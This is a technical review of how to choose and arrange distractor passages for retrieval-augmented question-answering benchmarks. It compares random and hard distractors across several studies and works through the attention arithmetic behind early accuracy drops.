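E_Q and E_D turn questions and documents into vectors, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes similarity to the answer. If the retriever measures similarity by the inner product, a passage's new score is its similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer. With λ = 1, a passage with a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.60 to the answer scores 0.20, while one with similarities of 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.40 and ranks higher. The search should therefore favor passages that are on the question's subject but not similar to the answer.

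Amiraz and colleagues settled on a λ of 1. At 2, the search drifted off topic and the average distracting effect was only 0.08, while at 0.5 it returned almost the same passages as the standard search. They also tried removing only the part of the question's vector that points in the answer's direction and got similar results.

They ran both searches with and without reranking, in which a second model reads the question together with each of the top 20 passages and reorders them. From each of the four resulting lists they took the highest passage that did not support the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the passages for the other four sources:

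| Generated type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Covers a closely related subject without the answer | Robert Lincoln's date of birth |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would be different | Roman couples marking a fifth anniversary with a hunting trip, for a question on the traditional gift |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | Calling it a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
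| Uncertain claim | Gives a wrong answer with a disclaimer | Saying that the pyramids may have been built with an encircling embankment |

Standard retrieval was among the most distracting sources on all four datasets, and reranking made its passages more distracting. Of the generated types, uncertain claims were the most distracting on average. Related-topic passages and answer-skewed retrieval without reranking were among the least distracting sources. The weak result for related-topic passages matters to benchmark builders because asking a model for one is probably the first prompt most people would try.

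The advantage of reranking makes sense, since an irrelevant passage that two models rank highly is likely to look like an answer to the reading model too. Cuconasu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024. Llama 2's accuracy was about two points lower with distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained against hard negatives, than with distractors from their usual retriever. The irrelevant passages that better search systems return are therefore harder distractors.

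Reranked standard retrieval supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other source, but another source did better for about 48% of questions, so a benchmark builder who relies on search alone will miss many of the hardest passages. When Amiraz and colleagues took the most distracting passage from all eight sources for each question, most of the scores were high. Some of that gain would come from any choice among eight passages, because the highest of eight scores tends to exceed a single score. The most distracting of eight search results would be a fairer comparison than the top result alone.

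### Whether the score predicts errors beside the gold passage

To check the score, Amiraz and colleagues put distractors next to gold passages from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They called a distractor weak if it scored below 0.2 and hard if it scored above 0.8. Each result averages the two possible orders of the passages:

| Reader | Gold only (%) | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
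|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Passages that led models to answer when shown alone also reduced every model's accuracy more when placed beside the gold passage. Hard distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor, but only to 80.1% with a weak one. The score is therefore useful for choosing candidate distractors, despite its limitations.

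The score itself defines "weak" and "hard", though, so the result validates the score but doesn't compare two independently defined kinds of text. Each model's own scores determine which passages count as hard for it, so the rows use different passages and can't be used to rank the models by robustness. The table also has no results for random passages. Even the weak distractors come from sources designed to stay near the question's subject, so the 4.9-point difference between weak and hard distractors for Llama-3.3-70B doesn't measure how much harder the hard ones are than random passages.

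The models' scores ranked the passages in much the same order, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. If so, a benchmark builder can rank candidate passages with one small model and expect the ones chosen to distract other models too.

An individual passage's score can still vary a great deal between models. One passage, for a question about who started "roses are red", mentions several wrong attributions and calls some of them mistaken. It scored 0.05 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.00 with Falcon-3-7B. Two models' scores can put most passages in the same order but differ on where in that order passages start to mislead. The seven models come from only three families, so a benchmark builder should check the chosen passages on newer models.

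### Training on high-scoring passages

Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether these passages make good training data. They trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used the top search results, a second used the reranked results, and a third used the most distracting passages from all eight sources. Half of the items in the third set also included a relevant passage.

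Training on the third set gave the highest overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, where training on reranked results did slightly better (51.2% against 50.4%). The third set's largest advantage over the other two was on WebQuestions, where Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.7%, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results.

Most of the gain came from questions for which no passage in the context supported the answer. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.9% of these correctly after training on the distracting passages and 58.4% after training on reranked results. When a relevant passage was present, the two versions scored 87.0% and 87.5%, respectively. Without a supporting passage, a model can answer only from memory, so the training seems to have improved its ability to ignore bad evidence more than its ability to use good evidence.

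The gain could also come from the share of training items with no relevant passage, which was half in the third set. The published averages imply that only about a fifth of the Natural Questions test items had no relevant passage in ordinary search results. Training on ordinary search results in which half the items also lack a relevant passage would separate the two explanations.

### What a random baseline adds

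Let S₀ be a reader's accuracy with only the gold passage, Sᵣ its accuracy when the builder adds random passages, and Sₕ its accuracy when the builder adds hard distractors instead. The total loss then splits into two parts:

S₀ − Sₕ = (S₀ − Sᵣ) + (Sᵣ − Sₕ)

When hard distractors lower a model's score, part of the drop comes from adding any text, and the rest comes from the distractors being harder than random passages. The second part can't be calculated without also testing the model with random passages.

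Cuconasu and colleagues measured both parts on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words, so their random and related passages had nearly the same length. The number of added passages and the place of the gold one were also the same in both conditions. These are their results with eight added passages, where "gold last" means that the gold passage came right before the question:

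| Reader | Gold only (%) | Related, gold last | Random, gold last | Related, gold first | Random, gold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.4 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| MPT | 21.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Phi-2 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 38.1 |
| Falcon | 43.3 | 24.2 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 25.4 |

In all eight comparisons, models scored lower with related passages than with random ones, by 5 to 19 points. The effect of adding random passages varied far more, from a gain of 9 points for MPT to a loss of 25 for Llama 2 when the gold passage came first. Distractors were therefore harder than random text whether or not the random text helped. The surprising 2024 result concerned only whether random text helps.

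The much-quoted 35% gain is also relative, and it comes from a different test in which the gold passage was not always present. Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four search results and 25.3% after Cuconasu and colleagues added 15 random passages. Reddit passages and sentences made of random words both helped more than random Wikipedia passages. Random words can't supply useful information, so the gain probably had some other cause.

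Mazuryk and colleagues found a likely explanation in the instructions for why adding random passages raised scores. The original setup limited outputs to 15 tokens, asked for at most five, and told the model to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer. It also gave chat models the text without their usual chat format. Under these conditions, models often failed with the gold passage alone for reasons unrelated to reading. Llama 3 scored 14.6% with only the gold passage and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. In 73.6% of its outputs, it wrote a placeholder such as a blank line followed by "extract max 5 tokens".

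With the chat format, a 100-token limit and no "NO-RES" option, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Results still depended somewhat on wording, since a prompt that let the model say it was unsure produced a two-point gain for Qwen2.5. Compressing the models to 4 bits had looked like another possible cause, but it was not the main one.

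A builder should therefore inspect the outputs in the gold-only condition before interpreting any difference. If S₀ is too low because the program cuts answers short, added text can seem harmless or even helpful. But Mazuryk and colleagues tested only the random passages under the improved settings, so their study doesn't show how much harder related passages would be with a sensible prompt.

### Random and hard text in NoisyBench

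In January 2026, Lee and colleagues compared random and hard distractors on newer models with their benchmark, NoisyBench. It adds text to 11 existing tests of reading, reasoning, alignment and tool use, with 2,766 items in each condition. The random condition draws on 100 documents sampled from a long-context version of HotpotQA. A further condition, which uses unrelated chat histories, is left out here. On two of the three reading tests, the scores were:

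| Reader | MuSiQue: none | Random | Hard | MultihopRAG: none | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
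| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 |

Random text accounts for 2.3 of the 49.9 points Gemini-2.5-Pro lost on MuSiQue, leaving 47.6 that random text does not explain. DeepSeek-R1 on MultihopRAG is the clearest exception, losing 29 points with random documents and only 6.7 with hard negatives. A benchmark builder looking only at this model would conclude that random text makes the harder test.

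Hard negatives are usually harder for a reader than random documents, but less consistently outside the reading tests. Hard negatives gave the lower score in 19 of 21 comparisons on the three reading tests, and in 53 of 77 across all 11 tests. Random documents gave the lower score in 21 of the 77, often on the alignment questions, and the remaining three were ties.

On BBQ, a test of social bias, random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0% to 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 87.0%. Hard negatives lowered them to 60.5% and 33.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute these last two scores to random distractors in their text, but their results table lists them under hard negatives. The BBQ results therefore don't support their claim that random text alone causes severe misalignment.

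Several features of the benchmark make the size of the gaps uncertain. Lee and colleagues don't report matching the datasets' own hard negatives to the random documents in number or length. Most tasks also count an item as solved if any one of several sampled answers is right. The number of attempts is eight where the original test sets none. A reader that is right in only a quarter of its attempts would then still score about 90%:

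1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

Such a score can hide how often a distractor misleads a model, and it isn't comparable with the single-answer accuracies in the other studies.

The same model also scores very differently in different parts of the paper. With hard negatives, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the main results but 61.0 as the untrained baseline for the training experiments. Its scores on MuSiQue were 22.2 and 46.5. The gap between random and hard text on MultihopRAG is 32 points in the first set of results and about 3 in the second. The experimental settings may therefore matter as much as the distractors, and the largest drops need to be replicated before they are treated as typical.

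The reported drop of "up to 80%" depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives low scores a lot of weight. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, mostly because the model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. Its ordinary average fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of the kind of text from that of its length. Lee and colleagues mixed random documents, chat histories and hard negatives at a constant total length, and mixtures that included hard negatives lowered scores more than the one that did not. They also grouped all the distractors by similarity to the question. Accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens from the least similar group to the most similar. Token use is a useful second measure of difficulty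 because a distractor can make a model reason for longer without changing its answer.

Training helped only partly. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across the 11 tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered this average to 16.7, while reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. On MuSiQue, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 17.5 to 20.5.

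NoisyBench's results are closer to the 2024 results than they seem. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average loss of 9% with random documents comes largely from science questions and tool use. On the three reading tests it lost between 0.5 and 3 points, close to what Mazuryk and colleagues found with a sensible prompt. Other models lost more, up to 15 points on MuSiQue, possibly in part because NoisyBench adds more text. Most of its distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, while the 2024 study added at most 18 passages of 100 words.

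### Generated passages against passages from other questions

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (November 2026) tests Mistral-7B on the same 500 TriviaQA questions and evidence with two kinds of added passages. For each question, the model read the first five passages from a shuffled pool of up to five evidence passages and five added ones. It scored 71.4% when the added passages were evidence for other questions and 41.6% when they were generated texts with a plausible wrong answer.

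Extra length can't explain the 30-point difference, because the generated texts were only two or three sentences long, while the passages from other questions could run to 1,000 characters. Being short may even have made the generated texts more misleading, since the wrong answer is easier to find in a short text. The researchers also shuffled the two sets of pools separately, so a question could have more evidence in one condition than in the other, but this should roughly even out over 500 questions.

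A more serious limitation is that the generated passages contradict the evidence, so part of the gap reflects which claim the reader model accepts. Mistral-7B also wrote the passages it was tested on, and they might mislead another model less. There is no score for the evidence alone, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from adding text and how much comes from that text being false.

Filtering the passages didn't narrow the gap. When Mistral-7B first rated every passage for relevance and then read the five it rated highest, it scored 78.2% with passages from other questions and 47.8% with generated ones. Both scores were six or seven points higher than without filtering, so the generated passages remained about 30 points harder. Generated passages therefore have a practical advantage in a benchmark, because random ones are easy to remove before the model answers.

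### The controls a fair comparison needs

Both conditions should use the same questions, and the builder should compare them question by question. For n questions, with v as the reader's score on one of them, the extra difficulty is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ [v(qᵢ, gold + random) − v(qᵢ, gold + hard)]

Using the same questions in both conditions matters most when the effect is small. In the test by Luo and colleagues, gpt-5-mini's accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower with four hard distractors than with four random ones, a net difference of 11 questions out of 270. A gap that small could easily arise by chance if the two conditions used different questions.

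The distractor and random conditions should also have the same number of added passages and the same total length, since even random text hurts performance. The gold passage should be in the same position in both. The random passages should come from the same kind of source as the distractors, or the reader may recognize them by their style.

Luo and colleagues meet these conditions better than most. They use the hard distractors from other questions as random documents, so both sets come from the same collection and have the same range of lengths. The source document stays in the same place for every model at a given number of added documents. The typical context is still slightly longer in the hard condition, by 11% with two added documents and 6% with four.

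| Reader | Source only (%) | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Only gpt-5-mini did worse with hard distractors at both two and four documents, and its difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two sizes. The other models did worse with hard distractors at one size and better at the other. Each score comes from a single run, so a gap of one or two points may be noise.

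The next table sets the extra difficulty in the four direct comparisons beside their controls. All four used the same questions in both conditions.

| Comparison | Equal number | Equal length | Equal position | Random minus hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues, eight passages | Yes | Nearly | Yes | 5 to 19 |
| Lee and colleagues, MuSiQue | Not reported | Not reported | Both before the question | 2 to 52 |
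| *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Yes, in the pool | No | Shuffled separately | 30 |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Within about 11% | Yes | −1.5 to 4 |

The two comparisons with the best controls have the smaller gaps, but that doesn't prove that poor controls caused the larger ones, because the distractors and models differ too. The generated passages assert a wrong answer, while Luo and colleagues only required documents on the same subject that lacked the right answer. They also tested much newer models than those of 2024. To find out which difference matters, a builder could keep Luo and colleagues' questions, lengths and positions, and replace the hard distractors with real documents that each support a specific wrong answer.

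## Setting the number, share and position of distractors

After choosing the distractors, the builder has to decide how long the context should be, how many distractors it should hold, what share of them should be hard and where to put the gold passage. It is easy to change several of these settings at once. Adding ten hard distractors to a context with ten random ones doubles the number of distractors, raises the hard share from zero to half, lengthens the text and probably moves the gold passage. If the score then falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

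Some studies vary one setting and hold the others fixed. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) varies the length of the context while keeping the evidence the same. It keeps a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and adds pieces of unrelated text before that window until the context reaches 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total length constant. They started from MuSiQue's 20 paragraphs per question and removed distractors until 15, 10, 8 or only the gold paragraphs remained. To make up the lost length, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the gold information in about the same place. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored up to 10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2's scores hardly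 changed. When the distractors were random paragraphs, the larger models did better with more documents. Part of the gain from fewer documents may come from the added text, since the rest of a gold paragraph's page may mislead less than the distractors it replaced.

### The first few hard distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink* (May 2026), Gao and colleagues held context length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors. They built contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens for questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. Their hard distractors were Wikipedia passages found with BM25, a search formula similar to TF-IDF that gives less weight to each further repetition of a word and corrects for passage length. GPT-4o-mini then removed any passage that contained the answer. The remaining passages did not have to offer a wrong answer, so many may have no lure.

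The rest of the context was either random Wikipedia passages or a filler text repeated over and over, which begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Gao and colleagues kept all the distractors to about 100 to 150 tokens and shuffled them together with the gold passage. This table gives the accuracy on Natural Questions with filler at 128,000 tokens, for 200 questions per setting:

| Reader | 0% hard | 1% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
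|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 50% |

The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost between 0% and 100% hard distractors was already lost at 10%. If every hard distractor did equal harm, this share would be 10%. Gao and colleagues report 58% for Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but their published accuracies give 63%, and 58% is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. By either figure, more than half of the loss had occurred by 10%.

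The early loss is smaller in other settings. Qwen3-Next-80B lost 18 points on PopQA, 4 of them by the time hard distractors made up 10% of the passages. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on Natural Questions until the share of hard distractors passed 20%. The early share of the loss is also unstable when the total loss is small, because with 200 questions a score near 70% can be off by about six points in either direction. On HotpotQA with random passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0% with no hard distractors, 43.5% with 10% and 48.0% with 100%, so the loss at 10% is 550% of the total loss. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 91.0% on PopQA with only random passages at 128,000 tokens also looks like a mistake, because the model scored 74.5% at 64,000 tokens and 41.0% once 1% of the passages were hard.

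The measured effect of hard distractors also depends on the weaker text they are compared with. On HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% with filler, 69.0% with random passages and about the same with only hard distractors. Hard distractors therefore show a loss of about 21 points when compared with filler, but almost no loss when compared with random passages.

Filler can also make the gold passage too easy to spot. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) hid fictional biographies either among other biographies or in essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Qwen2.5-7B-1M did better with the essays, and the gap grew from 7.9% when it had to find one fact to 88.9% in the hardest version, where it had to find many. A Wikipedia passage surrounded by sentences about grass and sky probably stands out even more.

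### Why the curve can bend early

Gao and colleagues attribute the early loss to how attention works. Each time a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a relevance score, called a logit. It then raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, so the attention weights add up to 1. A passage can therefore gain attention only if other text loses some. The exponential also magnifies differences, so a token whose logit is one point higher gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

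Suppose the context holds one gold passage and N distractors, all equally long, and a share p of the distractors is hard. Let the logits be g for the gold passage, h for hard distractors and w for weak ones. The attention on the gold passage is its own pull divided by everyone's:

A(p) = e^g / (e^g + (1 − p)N e^w + pN e^h)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^g gives

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb), with a = N e^(w − g) and b = N e^(h − g)

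Here a is the total pull of the distractors relative to the gold passage if all of them are weak, and b is the same quantity if all of them are hard. Gao and colleagues also include a term for the question and instructions, but it doesn't affect the argument.

With 100 distractors and logits of 9 for the gold passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for a weak one, a is 100e^(−8), or about 0.03, and b is 100e^(−1), or about 36.8.

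| Hard distractors out of 100 | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first ten hard distractors take away 0.76 of the attention, and the other ninety take away only 0.19. At first the gold passage has almost no competition, so a single strong rival makes a large difference. A fiftieth rival takes most of its attention from the other 49. The slope of the curve makes the same point:

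A′(p) = −(b − a) / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)²

The denominator grows with p, so each additional hard distractor does less harm than the one before it. In this example, the curve is about 1,300 times as steep at p = 0 as at p = 1.

The formula assumes that all hard distractors have the same logit, that a passage's logit does not depend on the rest of the context, and that position has no effect. It also describes a single attention calculation, whereas a model runs many of them, called heads, in every layer.

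Gao and colleagues measured attention logits in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 1% to 2% of heads that most strongly pick out the gold passage. The gold passage's logits were about 7 to 10 points higher than those of filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than those of hard distractors. The average difference between these two margins was 5.83, so a hard token gets about e^5.83, or 340, times as much attention as a filler token. At a 10% share, hard distractors would then receive about 97% of the attention given to all distractors. The difference shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Logits therefore depend on the rest of the context, but in a way that makes the early drop steeper.

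Attention is a much weaker guide to accuracy. In the worked example, the gold passage gets only 3% of the attention, yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62.0% of the questions correctly when all the other passages were hard distractors. A little attention in the right heads may be enough, and the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use the formula to fix the problem. Dividing every logit by 0.9 before the exponential should favor the highest-scoring passage, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They attribute this to the model having been trained without the adjustment. That may be right, but it also means that more attention on the gold passage does not reliably produce more correct answers. The formula gives good reason to expect an early drop but can't predict its size.

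### Share or number

Gao and colleagues describe their results by share, but under their formula the number of hard distractors should matter more than their share when the other text is filler. Filler attracts almost no attention, so a is close to zero and the attention on the gold passage is roughly 1 / (1 + pb). Since pb equals pN e^(h − g), where pN is the number of hard distractors, 25 of them should do about as much harm in a short context as in a long one.

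Their published scores allow a rough check. At about 125 tokens per passage, these are the losses for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with filler:

| Context (tokens) | Hard share | Hard passages, roughly | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy with them (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 40% | 25 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| 16,000 | 20% | 25 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 5.0 |
| 32,000 | 10% | 25 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 8.0 |
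| 64,000 | 5% | 25 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 5.0 |
| 32,000 | 80% | 200 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 16.5 |
| 64,000 | 40% | 200 | 87.5 | 73.5 | 14.0 |
| 128,000 | 20% | 200 | 87.0 | 70.5 | 16.5 |

The loss tracks the number of hard passages more closely than their share. When they made up 40% of the distractors, the loss was 5 points in one context and 14 in another. With 25 hard passages, it was 5 to 8 points whether they made up 5% of the distractors or 40%. Qwen3-Next-80B shows the same pattern, losing 2.5 to 5.5 points with 25 hard passages and 7.5 to 10 with 200. Qwen2.5-7B is less regular, losing 18 to 34 points with 200.

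This probably explains why the early drop is weak in short contexts. Ten percent of the context is about three passages at 4,000 tokens and about a hundred at 128,000, so using 10% hard distractors creates very different tests at different lengths.

The number of hard distractors doesn't determine difficulty on its own either, because enough weaker text can also lower accuracy. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the same 100 HotpotQA questions at seven context lengths. Each context kept the question's eight original distractors and added paragraphs from a general pool. The original distractors made up about 30% of all distractors at 4,000 tokens and 0.2% at 512,000. Exact match stayed around 0.66 up to 32,000 tokens and then fell to 0.57 at 512,000.

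### What a filter gains

Filtering out distractors also shortens the context, so an improvement could come from either change. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two with a pair of filters that both cut a context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens:

| | Hard share at 131,000 tokens | At 47,000 | At 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hard passages | 80% | 44% | 3% |
| Removing random passages | 20% | 56% | 97% |

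On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both filters raised accuracy by nearly the same amount until the context was down to 47,000 tokens. The filter that removed hard passages did better than the other only in the last step, when almost no hard passages were left. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from the shorter context, and that targeting hard distractors helps further only if nearly all of them are removed.

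The second row is better evidence for this, because accuracy still rises even though that filter leaves about 26,000 tokens of hard passages in place throughout. But the filter removes random passages, which also compete for attention. With filler and no hard passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions at 4,000 tokens and 87.0% at 128,000, so length alone reduced its accuracy very little. Much of the gain attributed to a shorter context may therefore come from having fewer of these mild distractors. The comparison at 47,000 tokens is also less informative than it looks, because the two contexts have a similar mix at that length.

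A third experiment shortened the context while keeping the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts at all three shares, and Gao and colleagues again attribute the rise to length. However, shortening a context by four fifths at a constant share also removes four fifths of the hard passages, so this design can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of hard passages.

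### Whether other studies find the same curve

Few other studies test enough mixtures to draw a curve. In their main experiment, from September 2026, Ghaffari and colleagues fix the number of records at 300 and the length at about 20,000 tokens, and vary the topics of the 299 distractors. One question asks for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the gold record gives the answer as Dragonstone.

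| The 299 distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100 | 100 |
| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100 | 100 |
| The same sentence about other characters | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| The same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100 | 98.3 |

Confusable records can thus lower accuracy when number and length stay the same, but the evidence is weak. Claude's drop, the only statistically significant one, amounts to four wrong answers out of 36, and over a third of its calls failed and were not counted. A third model, Gemma 3, rejected 96% of the calls. Shared surnames are unlikely to have made the task easier, and a few lucky answers could explain the apparent improvement. The experiment also replaces all 299 distractors at once, so it can't show whether the first few cause most of the drop in accuracy.

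A smaller experiment in the same paper does vary the mixture, and its curve looks like the one in *The First Drop of Ink*. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among 50 distractor sentences, some of which were look-alikes that differed from the sentence with the code only in the number. Accuracy was 100% with no look-alikes, 67% with one, 33% with two, 7% with five and 0% with fifty. But nothing in the question identifies the right code, so these items fail the validity check. A reader who guessed among the candidates would score 50% with one look-alike, 33% with two, 17% with five and 2% with fifty. With 15 trials per point, guessing explains the results almost as well as any theory of attention does, and the steep curve measures how many answers are equally defensible.

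In MUDDLE, the August 2026 test on whole documents, the first two hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 2.6 points and the next two lowered it by another 3.0. Luo and colleagues added documents instead of replacing them, so the context got longer at each step. They also never mixed hard distractors with random ones, so either all or none of the distractors were hard.

Equal drops in score as distractors are added are consistent with the attention formula, which is nearly linear when distractors are weak. If two documents have a combined pull of 0.05 relative to the gold text, they lower its attention from 1 to 0.952, and two more like them lower it to 0.909. Three scores from a single run could also be too few to reveal a curve. By contrast, the second pair of invented passages by Bhuiya and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's score less than the first pair did.

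In the biography test, Yang and colleagues kept the length fixed and raised the chance that the other biographies mentioned the kind of fact the question asked for. Accuracy fell as these facts became more common, especially when the question asked for an age difference. They tested one model and report a strong negative correlation, which is as consistent with a steady decline as with an early drop. An early drop is well supported for BM25 passages in long contexts, but builders should check that it occurs with other kinds of distractor before relying on it.

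### Where the passages go

Position affects distractors as well as gold passages. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) used the distracting-effect score of Amiraz and colleagues to sort passages into weak and hard distractors. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages at a time, with the fifth closest to the question, and varied the positions of the gold passage and a hard distractor.

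| Position of the hard distractor | Gold 1st (%) | Gold 2nd | Gold 3rd | Gold 4th | Gold 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard distractor | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 3rd | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| 5th | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the gold passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by up to 3.7 points. Across the three gold positions that all rows share, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points when placed in the middle and 7.4 points when placed at the end. Position can matter much more when passages contradict each other. In MisleadQA, putting the false passage first made models choose the lure far more often.

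With ordinary search results, the order hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 68.5% and 71.7% across five ways of arranging the top five results, and no arrangement did significantly better or worse than shuffling. This is probably because search engines rank both gold passages and the most distracting ones near the top, so an arrangement that moves one to a favorable position tends to move the other there too. Benchmark builders can't count on this balance, because a hard distractor misleads a model more than the random passage it replaces.

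No position for the gold passage is neutral for every model. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better answers when the relevant passages were near the end. When Ghaffari and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on 40 questions with 20 passages each, accuracy was 52.5% with the gold passage first and between 32.5% and 40.0% with it elsewhere. Always putting the gold passage in the same place would therefore favor some models over others, and a model trained on such items could learn the position, as happened with AddSent.

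### Assembling the context

The simplest way to keep these effects apart is to fix the total length and replace random passages with hard ones of the same length. For a context of about 32,000 tokens, or 256 passages of 125 tokens, the conditions could be:

| Condition | Gold passages | Random passages | Hard distractors | Hard share of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
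| No hard distractors | 1 | 255 | 0 | 0% |
| One | 1 | 254 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Five | 1 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Twenty-five | 1 | 230 | 25 | 10% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 255 | 100% |

The steps are close together at the low end because the score may change fastest there. A test with only the last two conditions could miss most of the loss and make hard distractors look harmless. Each larger set should include the smaller one, so that a question's score changes only because of the added distractors. Few questions will have 255 good near misses, so the last condition may have to use weaker passages, and the builder should say so.

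The first two conditions are baselines for separating the drop in performance caused by adding any text from the drop caused by hard distractors. In the second condition, random passages work better than repeated filler because the gold passage stands out against filler.

The builder needs to test a second context length to separate the effect of the number of distractors from the effect of their share. At 64,000 tokens, 25 hard distractors make up about 5% of the total and 51 make up about 10%. If 25 distractors cause the same loss at both lengths, the number matters more for that test. If 51 in the longer context cause the same loss as 25 in the shorter one, the share matters more. Published results should therefore give the context length, the number of hard distractors and their share.

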